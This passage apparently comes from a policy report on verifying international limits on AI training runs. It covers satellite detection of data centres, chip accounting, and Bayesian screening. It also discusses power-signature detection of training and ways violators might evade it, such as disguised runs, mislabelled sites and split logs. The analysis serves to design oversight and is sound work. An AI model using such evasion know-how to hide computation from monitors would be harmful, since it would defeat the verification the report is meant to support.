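Finding a data centre in a large country is also harder than recognising one in a picture. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* deals mainly with sites of at least 50 to 100 MW. It warns that analysts may not be able to identify even these from scratch, because the buildings can look too generic. It describes automated detection as still mostly conceptual.

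In practice, public researchers use leads to decide where to look. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes starting with news, earlier research and satellite images, then studying each site through permits and company documents. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, this process has identified facilities that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although Epoch AI was looking only for large facilities. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI says that some sites will be too obscure to appear in any news report, rumour or database, and that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing. So 10 MW is probably the size at which an analyst who is already looking in the right place can recognise an unconcealed data centre. Finding the right place is a separate problem, for which nobody has published a success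 rate.

### Checking what companies say

Satellite images work better for checking claims about a site whose location is known. The Federation of American Scientists tried this on a 100 MW data centre that the company Khazna was building at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. On 21 April 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and what appear to be the steel supports were only nearing completion in August, though the company may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna had first said that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, and later gave December 2026 for the initial phase.

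In the other case, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, but photographs taken from an aeroplane in April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones. It then received approval for 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12.

The images contradicted Khazna's statement and xAI's permits, but neither case involved a secret training run. Khazna probably wanted good publicity, and xAI presumably wanted more power than its permits allowed. An analyst who finds a mismatch between a party's declaration and an image should first ask how often this happens at innocent sites. If two-thirds of violators and a third of innocent builders have such a mismatch, finding one only doubles the odds of a violation.

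### Two violators among 30,000 sites

Suppose an agency screens 30,000 sites, the upper estimate for the number of data centres above 0.1 MW, and two of them hide a violation. If the screening detects 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of compliant sites, the agency should expect 1.8 true leads and about 1,500 false ones, so roughly one lead in 830 would be real.

The agency could then put the flagged sites through two more screens of the same quality. If the screens are independent, an innocent site that one screen wrongly flagged is no more likely than any other innocent site to be flagged by the next.

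| Screens passed | True leads | False leads | Share of leads that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.8 | 1,500 | 0.1% |
| Two | 1.6 | 75 | 2% |
| Three | 1.5 | 4 | 28% |

By Bayes's rule, each screen multiplies the odds that a flagged site is a violator by 18. Three screens reduce 30,000 sites to about five, few enough to inspect. But each screen also misses a tenth of the real violators that reach it, so there is a 47% chance that the three together miss at least one of the two violators.

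Starting with fewer candidates also helps. With 1,325 sites, the upper estimate for data centres above 10 MW, three screens would bring the share of true leads to 90%. But Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim's 2023 estimate probably leaves out many Chinese facilities and many that companies run for themselves. It also leaves out mines and factories that look like data centres. For the larger pool, a 90% detection rate is far too optimistic, because most of the sites would be below the size at which satellites are known to work.

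### When two sensors see the same thing

The 28% figure holds only if the screens are independent, but real sensors often respond to the same feature. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a thermal satellite image of a large bitcoin mine, with heat visible across the cooling systems, transformers and electrical yards. An ordinary satellite camera could flag the mine because it has so much cooling equipment. The thermal sensor would then flag it again because that equipment is hot, and an analyst might count the second flag as confirmation.

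Suppose the second sensor has the same 90% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate when tested alone, but flags 80% of the innocent sites that the first sensor flagged and 95% of the violators it flagged. The agency is then left with 1.7 true leads and 1,200 false ones, whereas an independent sensor would have left 75 false ones. The second sensor multiplies the odds that a lead is true by about 1.2, instead of 18. With a third sensor of the same kind, the share of true leads would still be below 0.2%.

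Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and power records as independent. That is reasonable for concealed data centres, since a building with a disguised roof still draws power, but not for other facilities that resemble data centres. A 20 MW cryptocurrency mine draws 20 MW from the grid and must shed 20 MW of heat, so it would trigger both checks.

Records of what a site's owner bought come closer to an independent check on thermal images, because a cryptocurrency mine can also have a warm roof but does not need AI chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests that suppliers' public statements and confidential documents could reveal hidden sites, since data centres contain many specialised components besides the chips. It also recommends combining images with news reports, social media posts and inspections of suspect sites. A photograph that a builder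 posts online is more useful than a second thermal image because it depends little on how warm the roof is.

### Chips without a known owner

An analyst can also count the chips that manufacturers have made and subtract those whose owners are known. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, the researchers attribute 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of this remainder is traceable too. That would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

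A million chips would fill 50 buildings like the one in the example case. But a chip is untraced whenever the person counting has no record of its owner, and there are plenty of dull reasons for that:

- Resale. A small cloud company buys its servers from a dealer, and the manufacturer's books show only the dealer.
- Inventory. Chips sit in a warehouse because the building they are meant for has no power yet.
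- Breakage. If 2% of all chips had failed and gone to scrap without a record, that alone would account for 400,000.
- Poor records. One document counts servers and another counts chips, or a company changes its name between two purchases.

Nuclear inspectors call the corresponding gap "material unaccounted for". They investigate it without presuming theft, because measurement errors and residue in the pipes cause such gaps even in plants where nothing has been stolen.

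The limit of a million can also be too low, because chips with a known owner may not be where the owner is supposed to keep them. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by late 2025, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The remaining 50,000 or so would fill two and a half of the example buildings, though Epoch AI's estimate of how many chips Megaspeed diverted has a lower bound of zero.

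Sales records become less informative with each change of owner. C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Megaspeed has a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. An investigator who traces a chip to a company like Megaspeed can record an owner but may still not know which data centre holds the chip.

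National totals would not reveal a gap of 20,000 chips either. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up the chips China obtains through every channel, while a companion article estimated the total from the computing that Chinese models need. Each came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The two analysts compared results only after finishing, so their agreement is better corroboration than agreement between two sensors pointed at the same roof. But 20,000 chips are only 0.7% of that total, too small a difference between supply and demand to detect given the uncertainty of both estimates.

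### How much could stay hidden

Governments that could demand manufacturers' records should find more chips than outside researchers can. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips under the agreement it proposes. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote part of the plan, explains that most chips are in data centres too big and power-hungry to hide easily, and that governments could trace the rest through customer records from firms such as Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC. The group's median estimate is that a competent covert Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power.

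These figures are forecasters' judgments about a search that nobody has carried out. Public researchers have identified the owners of 78% of chips but the buildings that house only 15%, so the 98.5% figure depends on government powers closing almost all of a large gap. Those powers might do so if both governments cooperated and the records were good. The 0.5% is an estimate of how much a government could divert if it tried and did it well. It doesn't account for the probability that a government would try, which the group thinks may be low.

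The two estimates are not very consistent. The world has roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, so 0.5% is about 100,000. Astral Codex Ten applies the 98.5% to China's chips alone, and if China has 2.8 million, only 42,000 would stay hidden. It may have applied a worldwide average to a single country that was trying hard to cheat. Either amount would fill at least two buildings like the one in the example case, so the analyst cannot dismiss the site on the ground that the chips could not exist. The same percentages will also mean far more chips in future. The group's scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in early 2029, when 0.5% would be a million.

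### When a search finds nothing

Suppose the agency searches and finds no sign of a hidden site. How far that should reassure an analyst, given that a skilled cheat may leave nothing to find, depends on how likely the search was to find a site if there was one. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is

(1 − detection rate) / (1 − false-positive rate)

With a starting probability of 10% and a false-positive rate of 5%, a clean result has these effects:

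| Chance that the search would detect a violation | Likelihood ratio of a clean result | Probability after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | 1% |
| 50% | 0.53 | 6% |
| 10% | 0.95 | 9.5% |
| 5% | 1 | 10% |

A search that finds no sign of an unconcealed 50 MW site might belong in the top row, and a clean satellite search for a 1 MW site near the bottom. Concealment also moves a case down the table. An analyst who says that a clever violator would have left no trace may therefore be right that a clean result should hardly lower the probability of a violation, but concealment is no reason to raise it. A flag and a clean result cannot both increase suspicion, because the probabilities after each outcome, weighted by how often that outcome occurs, must average out to the probability before the search. In the top row, a flag would raise the probability from 10% to 67%, so a clean result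 must lower it below 10%.

Missing evidence can raise suspicion only where an innocent party would probably have produced it. If an agreement required operators to keep logs and one site's logs were missing for exactly the three months in question, that would count against the party, because honest operators usually have them.

The analyst also has to know whether anyone looked. Epoch AI's public survey of large data centres tracks construction in the United States, according to the Federation of American Scientists, so the absence of a secret Chinese site from it is almost no evidence that China has none. Cloud can block the view for long periods in some regions, and recent high-resolution images cost hundreds to thousands of dollars each. If three independent searches each had a 50% chance of finding a site and all found nothing, they would lower a 10% probability that the site exists to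 under 2%. Repeating the same search helps less than people expect, because whatever hid the site from the first satellite pass will probably hide it from the second.

In the example case, the analyst could search sales records for a delivery of AI chips to the building. Suppose the records would show one in half of the cases where the building hides a violation and in a fifth of the cases where it does not, since some innocent owners also run AI chips. Finding no delivery would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.6 and lower the analyst's range from between 2% and 67% to between 1% and 56%. Finding one would have a ratio of 2.5 and raise the range to between 4% and 83%, so an analyst who started at the low end would still think the building probably innocent.

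## Telling prohibited computing and research from permitted work

A delivery record showing that AI chips went to the 20 MW building would not by itself establish a violation, because the party may use them for inference or for smaller training runs. The analyst also has to know what the chips were used for.

### Why some technologies are hard to police

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined how 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves affected the chances of arms control. They attribute much of the difference in those chances to two properties of the technologies. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use it.

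When uses are hard to distinguish, monitors need more information, which often requires inspections. Inspections are riskier for the host when the technology is widely integrated, because an inspector who comes to check one thing will see many others. A technology with both problems falls into what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", where monitors need access that governments are unlikely to grant.

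| Technology | Can outsiders tell the uses apart? | How widely used? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles, 1964 | no | few uses | talks on a freeze failed |
| Long-range missiles in silos, 1970s | yes | few uses | limits without on-site inspection |
| Nuclear plants | no | few uses | treaty with intrusive inspection |
| Biotechnology since 1953 | no | much of the economy | treaty without inspection |
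| AI data centres | the building yes, the computation no | much of the economy | no limits so far |

The two missile rows show that distinguishability can change. In 1964 Soviet space rockets and missiles shared boosters and launch sites. The Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch centres. American analysts could now tell them apart, and the United States stopped asking for inspections. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this happened because the missiles themselves had changed, and that it had little to do with better satellites. The parties to an AI agreement could try to create such differences deliberately, for example by confining large training runs to separate, declared sites.

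In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) places AI computing between missile silos and biotechnology. A cluster of thousands of chips is a conspicuous industrial plant, but it is as flexible as a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. The same cluster may serve customers, a research laboratory and an intelligence agency. To check the size of a training run, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the computation. This information would also reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computing and how its best laboratory works.

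Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone, but they were thinking mainly of military AI. A limit on training runs is a somewhat easier case because it depends on the size of a computation and not on its purpose. An oversized run would break the limit whether a bank or an army carried it out. The analyst doesn't have to judge intentions, but still has to work out what the building is, what its chips are doing and how much computation they have done.

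### A data centre or another steady user of power

A data centre is easy to confuse with a cryptocurrency mine or a cold-storage warehouse from the outside. A short visit would usually be enough to tell them apart, since racks of AI servers look nothing like refrigeration equipment. A mine that uses graphics chips would take longer to identify.

This confusion mostly produces false alarms, because ordinary industrial sites far outnumber covert clusters. It can also lead analysts to miss a violation. A violator might register its data centre as a mine, and an analyst who has already dismissed dozens of real mines would probably dismiss that one too.

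### Training or inference

In a large training run, thousands of chips each process a share of the data and then pause to exchange results before the next step. Power use falls by about 30% during the pause, and the cycle repeats roughly once a second. Chips running inference usually don't pause in unison, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

Satellite images and electricity bills don't show a one-second cycle in a training run's power use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, found that a meter on the site's power feed could detect the cycle by taking at least two readings a second. In their simulations, the meter detected at least 96% of training runs at sites that had declared only inference, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. With the most successful disguise they tried, 13% of runs went undetected through a full day of monitoring,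 but they needed 93% more computing to reach the same result.

These figures come from simulated power data, and the meter detects a rhythm that work other than training can share. Kimpson and colleagues tested their detectors on five loads that trained no model, including inference with requests arriving in regular pulses, an oscillating power controller and a non-AI program with a similar cycle. The detectors labelled each one as training at least 97% of the time. The 1% false-alarm rate therefore holds only when the other work lacks this rhythm, and they warn that running a large batch of test questions through a finished model may have it.

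Monitors with access to the chips can use other signals. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as temperature, power and memory use. When nobody tried to deceive it, their program caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work, a likelihood ratio of about 32. A flag is therefore strong evidence of training, but if only one monitored chip in 100 were training, about three-quarters of the flags would still be wrong. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a regulator looking for covert training would accept more false positives to avoid missing a run, while a cloud company would want fewer to avoid accusing its customers.

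The chips' own readings are useless if the operator can falsify them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* by clamping their own probe around the power cables of a single chip. They separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy using five-second recordings. A verifier using this method would need to enter the building and probably keep someone there.

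*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a way for inspectors to work with less access. An inspector reviews the code once, confirms that the chips are doing inference, and records their power draw at the same time. Later the inspector only checks that the power draw still matches the recording. An operator who innocently switched to a newer model would presumably change the power draw too, so the parties would have to agree on when to make a new recording.

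Power draw is a less reliable sign of training when developers use reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and software then adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and it often takes most of the computing. Metered power draw may therefore look much like that of ordinary inference, with the adjustments taking up only short intervals or a small share of the chips. Developers can also run the attempts and the adjustments at separate paces, which makes the chips' power draw less synchronized.

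Kimpson and colleagues tested an asynchronous training run, whose cycle varies in timing, but did not simulate reinforcement learning. Two of their three detection rules caught the asynchronous run only 47% and 59% of the time, though the third caught it every time. An analyst who expects training to follow a regular cycle will tend to miss violations with irregular timing.

### A run below the limit or above it

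In the example case, the party is allowed to do two runs of 6 × 10^25 FLOP in a row without declaring either, but a single run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would be a violation. Either option would heat the building equally for the same number of days. From outside, an analyst can at best estimate how much the chips could have computed in total.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, conclude that power readings alone put only a weak limit on the amount of computation, because the energy used per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's settings, all of which the operator controls. Their training detector has a related weakness, since smaller permitted runs produce the same kind of rhythm in the power readings as a prohibited one. To tell whether a run was prohibited, inspectors would need the operator's logs and some way to test them,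 such as repeating part of the computation under supervision.

An analyst who assumes that a building was used to its full capability will raise false alarms. Accepting the logs without checking them makes missed violations more likely, because an operator can record one large run as several small ones.

### Safety research or capability research

Some proposals would restrict research as well as computing, because better methods let a developer build more capable AI with the same chips. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would halt research likely to advance the most capable AI while leaving current applications available. Monitors would have to distinguish capability research, which makes models more powerful, from safety research, which tries to make them controllable.

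*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers how analysts might tell prohibited research from permitted work. Any physical search is limited in what it can find, because some algorithmic research needs very few chips. In a 2025 analysis, Peter Barnett examined the algorithmic innovations behind the large language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that developers had needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents for about half of these innovations. The computation involved was around 10^21 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the limit in the example case.

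An experiment on eight H100s draws about 8 kilowatts, as much as three or four electric kettles. The flagged building could power 2,500 of these experiments at once, and an ordinary office could power one. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of this size. Therefore, a warm roof and a satellite search that finds nothing both provide almost no evidence about research on this scale.

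The other half of the innovations took more computing. Scher also notes that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a project to advance the state of the art eventually needs bigger machines. Inspectors might catch it at that point by reviewing the code of every large run on monitored chips for methods that nobody knew before the restrictions began. This wouldn't work against a violator with a large secret cluster.

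Scher lists 28 mechanisms for checking research restrictions and places 17 under declared organisations or declared chips. For covert projects, Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering to work best. The evidence would then be mostly what people say, checked against physical traces. Scher concludes that it remains uncertain how easy verification would be, although Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates a halt, and might be expected to make it sound easy.

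Even with full access, inspectors could confuse permitted research with prohibited research. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both easier to control and more useful. Scher acknowledges that predicting the effects of research is inherently difficult, so an honest laboratory could register a safety project and later find that it had advanced capabilities. Inspectors who judge by results would call that a violation. Without access, the more likely error is missing a violation, because the experiments are too small to find.

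AI systems that do research themselves make prohibited work even harder to tell from permitted work. When a model designs experiments and writes the code for them, the chips are doing inference, which monitors would otherwise treat as harmless. IFP, an American think tank, has proposed "pacing", under which companies would move resources from risky automated AI research to uses such as running models for customers. To check that a company had done so, a monitor would need to know what the model was working on, and could not learn that from a power meter.

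### Writing a rule that monitors can check

Many of these confusions are easier to reduce by changing an agreement's text than by improving sensors. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a Safe AI Forum paper (Shih, Song et al., 2026), examines how the aims of AI governance can become concrete, checkable claims. It discusses three complementary ways to check them, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure.

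Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives as an example the claim that certain computing "is only being used for inference and not training". Amodo supplies verification hardware, so it has a commercial interest in such claims. This claim is far more specific than a promise to develop AI responsibly, but it still needs work because of reinforcement learning, where a cluster can contribute to training while doing only inference, by producing practice attempts for a model being trained elsewhere.

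The rule in the example case also looks precise until someone applies it. Three invented sites show what the words "training run" leave open.

| What happened | Strict reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| A run of 9 × 10^25, then 2 × 10^25 of further training on the same model | one run of 1.1 × 10^26: violation | two runs: compliant |
| Reinforcement learning with 9 × 10^25 of attempts and 3 × 10^25 of adjustments | 1.2 × 10^26: violation | 3 × 10^25: compliant |
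| A run of 8 × 10^25 that repeated 3 × 10^25 of work after crashes | 1.1 × 10^26: violation | 8 × 10^25: compliant |

Two agencies with the same complete and accurate logs could reach opposite findings at all three sites. California's disputes with AI companies were mostly of this kind. Suppose that 1% of sites break the rule as the parties meant it, and that 2% of the others exceed the limit only under a stricter reading that their operators never accepted. Even with perfect sensors, inspectors who apply the stricter reading would be wrong in about two-thirds of their findings of violation.

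A workable clause would specify which operations count, over what period, and which record will be used to judge compliance. Lawmakers often put off such definitions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that in 2022 the United States passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and four years later it still had not settled which incidents companies must report. An international agreement with the same gap would leave each government to judge its rival by its own definition.

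A precise limit may cover what monitors can measure rather than what worries governments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that even if states could reliably verify a limit on operations, they would still need a separate analysis of whether it reduces the danger. Negotiators can also narrow a rule until it covers only what they can check. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests. An AI agreement could similarly cap large training runs but leave small-scale research alone. That would give up some protection but spare analysts the judgments they are most likely to get wrong.

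### Whether AI can be counted and capped at all

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that AI arms control rests on a category error, because arms control counts and caps weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability. The same model can write a legal brief and help with a phishing campaign, and an inspector would find the same inventory in both cases. They say that hours of chip time, trained models and engineering talent are poorly suited to inspections or ceilings. They want the United States to deny China the inputs to AI instead. According to their disclosure, Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the section that contains this argument, and they edited it.

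Dodge and Hochberg's argument is strong against rules on how people use a finished model. It is weaker against a limit on training runs, because a very large run needs thousands of chips in one place or in closely linked places. Daley answers this kind of doubt by arguing that a large run is a reasonably visible industrial event, since it takes chips, power and coordination and can leave evidence before the model is finished. Dodge and Hochberg's alternative also depends on tracking chips, because a government that wants to keep them out of China has to know where they go. They themselves describe hardware as the most visible of the inputs they want to control.

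The industrial traces show that a large run was possible at a site, but much less about whether it happened. Daley accepts that training computation is a temporary measure, since models can gain abilities by computing for longer when they answer, without a new training run. Even Harack and colleagues, who are optimistic about rules on data centres, think that verifying some agreements would require major investment in new equipment. An analyst who has only satellite images and some trade records is still close to the position that Dodge and Hochberg describe.

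### Training or serving a model at the flagged site

If the analyst in the example case becomes certain that the building holds a real AI cluster, the probability of a violation is the chance that the cluster is training a model multiplied by the chance that such training exceeds 10^26 FLOP. The analyst has no body of past cases from which to estimate the first chance, and some of the available clues suggest training while others suggest the opposite.

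Ninety days of steady power use is some evidence of training, because demand for a public chatbot usually falls at night. A site that served the public would also need customers and heavy outside connections, which are hard to hide. But inference without customers, such as producing data or running AI agents, can also keep chips busy around the clock. The missing declaration isn't a sign of secrecy, since buildings don't have to be declared. Even a party with something to hide might not be training there. Scher expects that secret data centres could be used for experiments or unmonitored inference.

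If the analyst knows nothing more about a cluster than that it exists, one half is a reasonable assumption for the probability that it is used for training, but the report should also show the results for one-third and two-thirds. The main effect of assuming one half is to cap the probability of a violation at 50% when the only evidence is that the cluster exists, even if any training there would certainly exceed the limit.

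The same reasoning lowers the top of the analyst's earlier range. Satellite images do not show whether a cluster is used for training or inference, so the screen should flag innocent AI clusters as often as guilty ones. At the high starting probability, 100 comparable buildings would include 10 violators and, on the one-half assumption, at least 10 innocent clusters. With the earlier rates of 90% and 5%, the screen would flag 9 of each, along with 4 of the other 80 buildings. The probability of a violation after a flag is then at most 9 in 22, or 41%, down from 67% in the earlier calculation. At the low end of the range, it stays at about 2%.

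The evidence could become much stronger if the party let inspectors put a fast meter on the power feed. At the rates from the simulations, a detection would have a likelihood ratio of 96 and would raise the chance that the cluster is training from 50% to 99%. If a fifth of inference clusters also set off the detector because their work is rhythmic, the ratio would drop to about 5 and the probability to about 83%. Before relying on the meter, the analyst should find out how often it goes off at sites known to do only inference.

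## Estimating the size of a training run nobody observed

An analyst who thinks the chips in the 20 MW building are training a model still has to estimate whether the training passed 10^26 FLOP. Analysts have two standard formulas for this.

### Counting from the hardware or from the model

The first formula starts with the machines:

training FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the number of operations per second on the manufacturer's data sheet, and time is the length of the run in seconds. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that goes into training the model. Chips lose the rest while waiting for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30 to 50% as typical for large runs. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, in *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, recommended 30% for language models but said they were unsure. Utilisation tends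 to fall as runs grow, because the chips spend more time exchanging results. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this exchange slows training by 10 to 15% with only 64 chips, and carelessly scattering a job's machines around a 512-chip cluster can make the job take two or three times as long.

The second formula starts with the model:

training FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

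Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts. Tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training data, counted again each time the developer reuses them. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. One multiplication and one addition go into the model's prediction, and about four more operations go into working out how to correct the model. The formula leaves out attention, the calculation that relates each token to the others in a text, so it undercounts when the texts are long. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and for those models only the active parameters count.

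Epoch AI prefers the second formula because it doesn't require guessing utilisation, but an outsider assessing a covert project can almost never use it.

| Input | What an outsider has | Example case |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | an inference from power, cooling or sales records | 15,400 |
| Peak speed | a guess at the chip model and number format | 10^15 FLOP/s |
| Utilisation | a guess from published runs | 40% |
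| Time | days of steady power, but not what the chips did on them | 90 days |
| Parameters | nothing, unless the developer releases the model | unknown |
| Tokens | nothing, unless the developer gives a figure | unknown |

### Whether the flagged building could have done it

Nvidia's standard server draws 10.2 kW for eight H100s, or about 1.3 kW per chip. At that rate 20 MW supplies about 15,400 chips, fewer than the 20,000 that the rounder figure of 1 kW per chip gave earlier. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds, so the estimate is

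15,400 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million = 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is about half the limit, but the estimate could easily be wrong by more than a factor of two. Suppose its 90% range is a factor of 4 either way, from 1.2 × 10^25 to 1.9 × 10^26. Suppose also that the error is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the true value follows a bell curve around the logarithm of the estimate. Being four times too high is then as likely as being four times too low. On a bell curve, 90% of cases lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle, which gives

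standard deviation = ln 4 / 1.645 = 0.84

distance to the limit = ln(10^26 / (4.8 × 10^25)) / 0.84 = 0.87 standard deviations

About 19% of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so there is a 19% chance that a training run using the whole building for 90 days exceeded 10^26 FLOP. If the analyst is sure that the building holds an AI cluster and gives even odds that it is training, the probability of a violation is about 10%. The earlier ceiling of 41% on the probability that a flagged building is in violation assumed that every cluster doing training was over the limit. If only 19% of them were, about 1.7 of the 22 flagged buildings would be in violation, and the ceiling would drop to 8%.

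Most of the 19% chance comes from uncertainty about the hardware. With 15,400 H100s at 10^15 FLOP/s, utilisation would have to reach 84% to pass the limit in 90 days, far above what developers normally achieve. But the chips may not be H100s. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, rate Nvidia's newer B200 at about 2.5 H100-equivalents, and it draws much less than 2.5 times the power. The run may also use 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than 16-bit ones but double an H100's rated speed. At 40% of the doubled speed, the estimate becomes 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the chance of exceeding the limit rises to 48%.

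Other corrections would lower the estimate. The 1.3 kW per chip covers only the server. With Epoch AI's usual allowances for other computing equipment and for cooling, each chip takes 1.7 to 2.0 kW of the building's supply, so 20 MW would run only 9,800 to 11,500 chips. Huawei's chips also do less computing per watt than Nvidia's, which would lower the estimate further.

A factor of 4 may seem modest with so many doubts, but independent errors partly cancel out. Their logarithms combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle. If the 90% ranges are a factor of 2 for the number of chips, 3 for the speed of each and 1.5 for utilisation, the total is

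√((ln 2)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 1.5)²) = 1.36

which is a factor of 3.9. If all three were wrong in the same direction, the total would be 2 × 3 × 1.5 = 9.

### A bias that every estimate shares

Utilisation is the input most likely to be wrong in the same way every time, because analysts take it from the same few published runs. With the factor-of-4 range centred on each new estimate, the example case looks like this:

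| True average utilisation | Estimate | Chance of exceeding 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4 × 10^25 | 4% |
| 30% | 3.6 × 10^25 | 11% |
| 40% | 4.8 × 10^25 | 19% |
| 50% | 6.0 × 10^25 | 27% |
| 60% | 7.2 × 10^25 | 35% |

A covert builder with mixed, smuggled chips and a poor network might belong in the first row, and a party with better training software than anyone has published might belong in the last row.

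Watching the site for longer would not settle which row is right. Suppose an agency measures the building's power nine times. Each measurement has an independent error of up to a factor of 2, and the rest of the factor-of-4 range comes from assumptions that all nine calculations share. Averaging the nine narrows the range only from a factor of 4 to a factor of 3.4, and the chance that the run exceeded the limit falls from 19% to 16%. A thousand measurements would leave it at about 16%. An analyst who wrongly treated the nine results as fully independent would report 0.4%, and political leaders would hear that the party was almost certainly innocent.

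Power readings are a poor guide to utilisation. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) expects power and utilisation to rise together only when arithmetic is the bottleneck. Chips that are waiting on memory can look busy while useful training slows down. American analysts had a similar problem in the Cold War. They calibrated their formulas in Nevada, then overestimated the yields of Soviet nuclear tests because the rock under the Soviet site carried seismic waves better.

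Analysts can detect a shared bias by testing the method on a training run of known size. Few developers publish enough information for such a test, but one Chinese company did.

### Checking DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek, a company spun off from the hedge fund High-Flyer, released its model V3 in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. It puts chip time at 2.788 million hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, Nvidia's version of the H100 for the Chinese market, which has slower connections between chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million.

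The model formula gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

For the hardware formula, 2.788 million hours is 10^10 seconds of chip time. At 10^15 FLOP/s and 33% utilisation, this again gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Since 33% is within the normal range, the reported hours are consistent with the reported model.

Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* made the same check in early 2025 and found an implied utilisation of 23%. The two percentages describe the same achieved speed, but Epoch AI divided it by the 8-bit peak, 1.5 × 10^15 for the type of H800 it assumed, because DeepSeek trained partly in 8-bit numbers. An analyst who multiplied the 23% by 10^15 instead would underestimate the run by a third. Epoch AI saw no evidence that DeepSeek had under-reported, and if anything found the run surprisingly expensive for a model of that design.

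The match between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because DeepSeek supplied nearly all the inputs. Outsiders can count the parameters in the published model, but they have to trust DeepSeek's figures for tokens and hours. The check rules out a careless lie about one figure, but a careful liar would have made the figures match. The choice of parameter count also matters. Multiplying by all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 18 times too high. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a ban above 10^25 FLOP, so under their rule that mistake would make a compliant run look like a violation.

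Analysts can test an outside estimate against R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built on V3. The R1 paper did not give the cost of the extra training. Epoch AI estimated it at about $1 million, and the biggest unknown was the number of practice answers per training step. In September 2025 DeepSeek published its own figure of $294,000 in Nature. CTV News' *China’s DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* reports that the work used 512 H800s. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* adds that the figure excludes the roughly $6 million spent on the base model.

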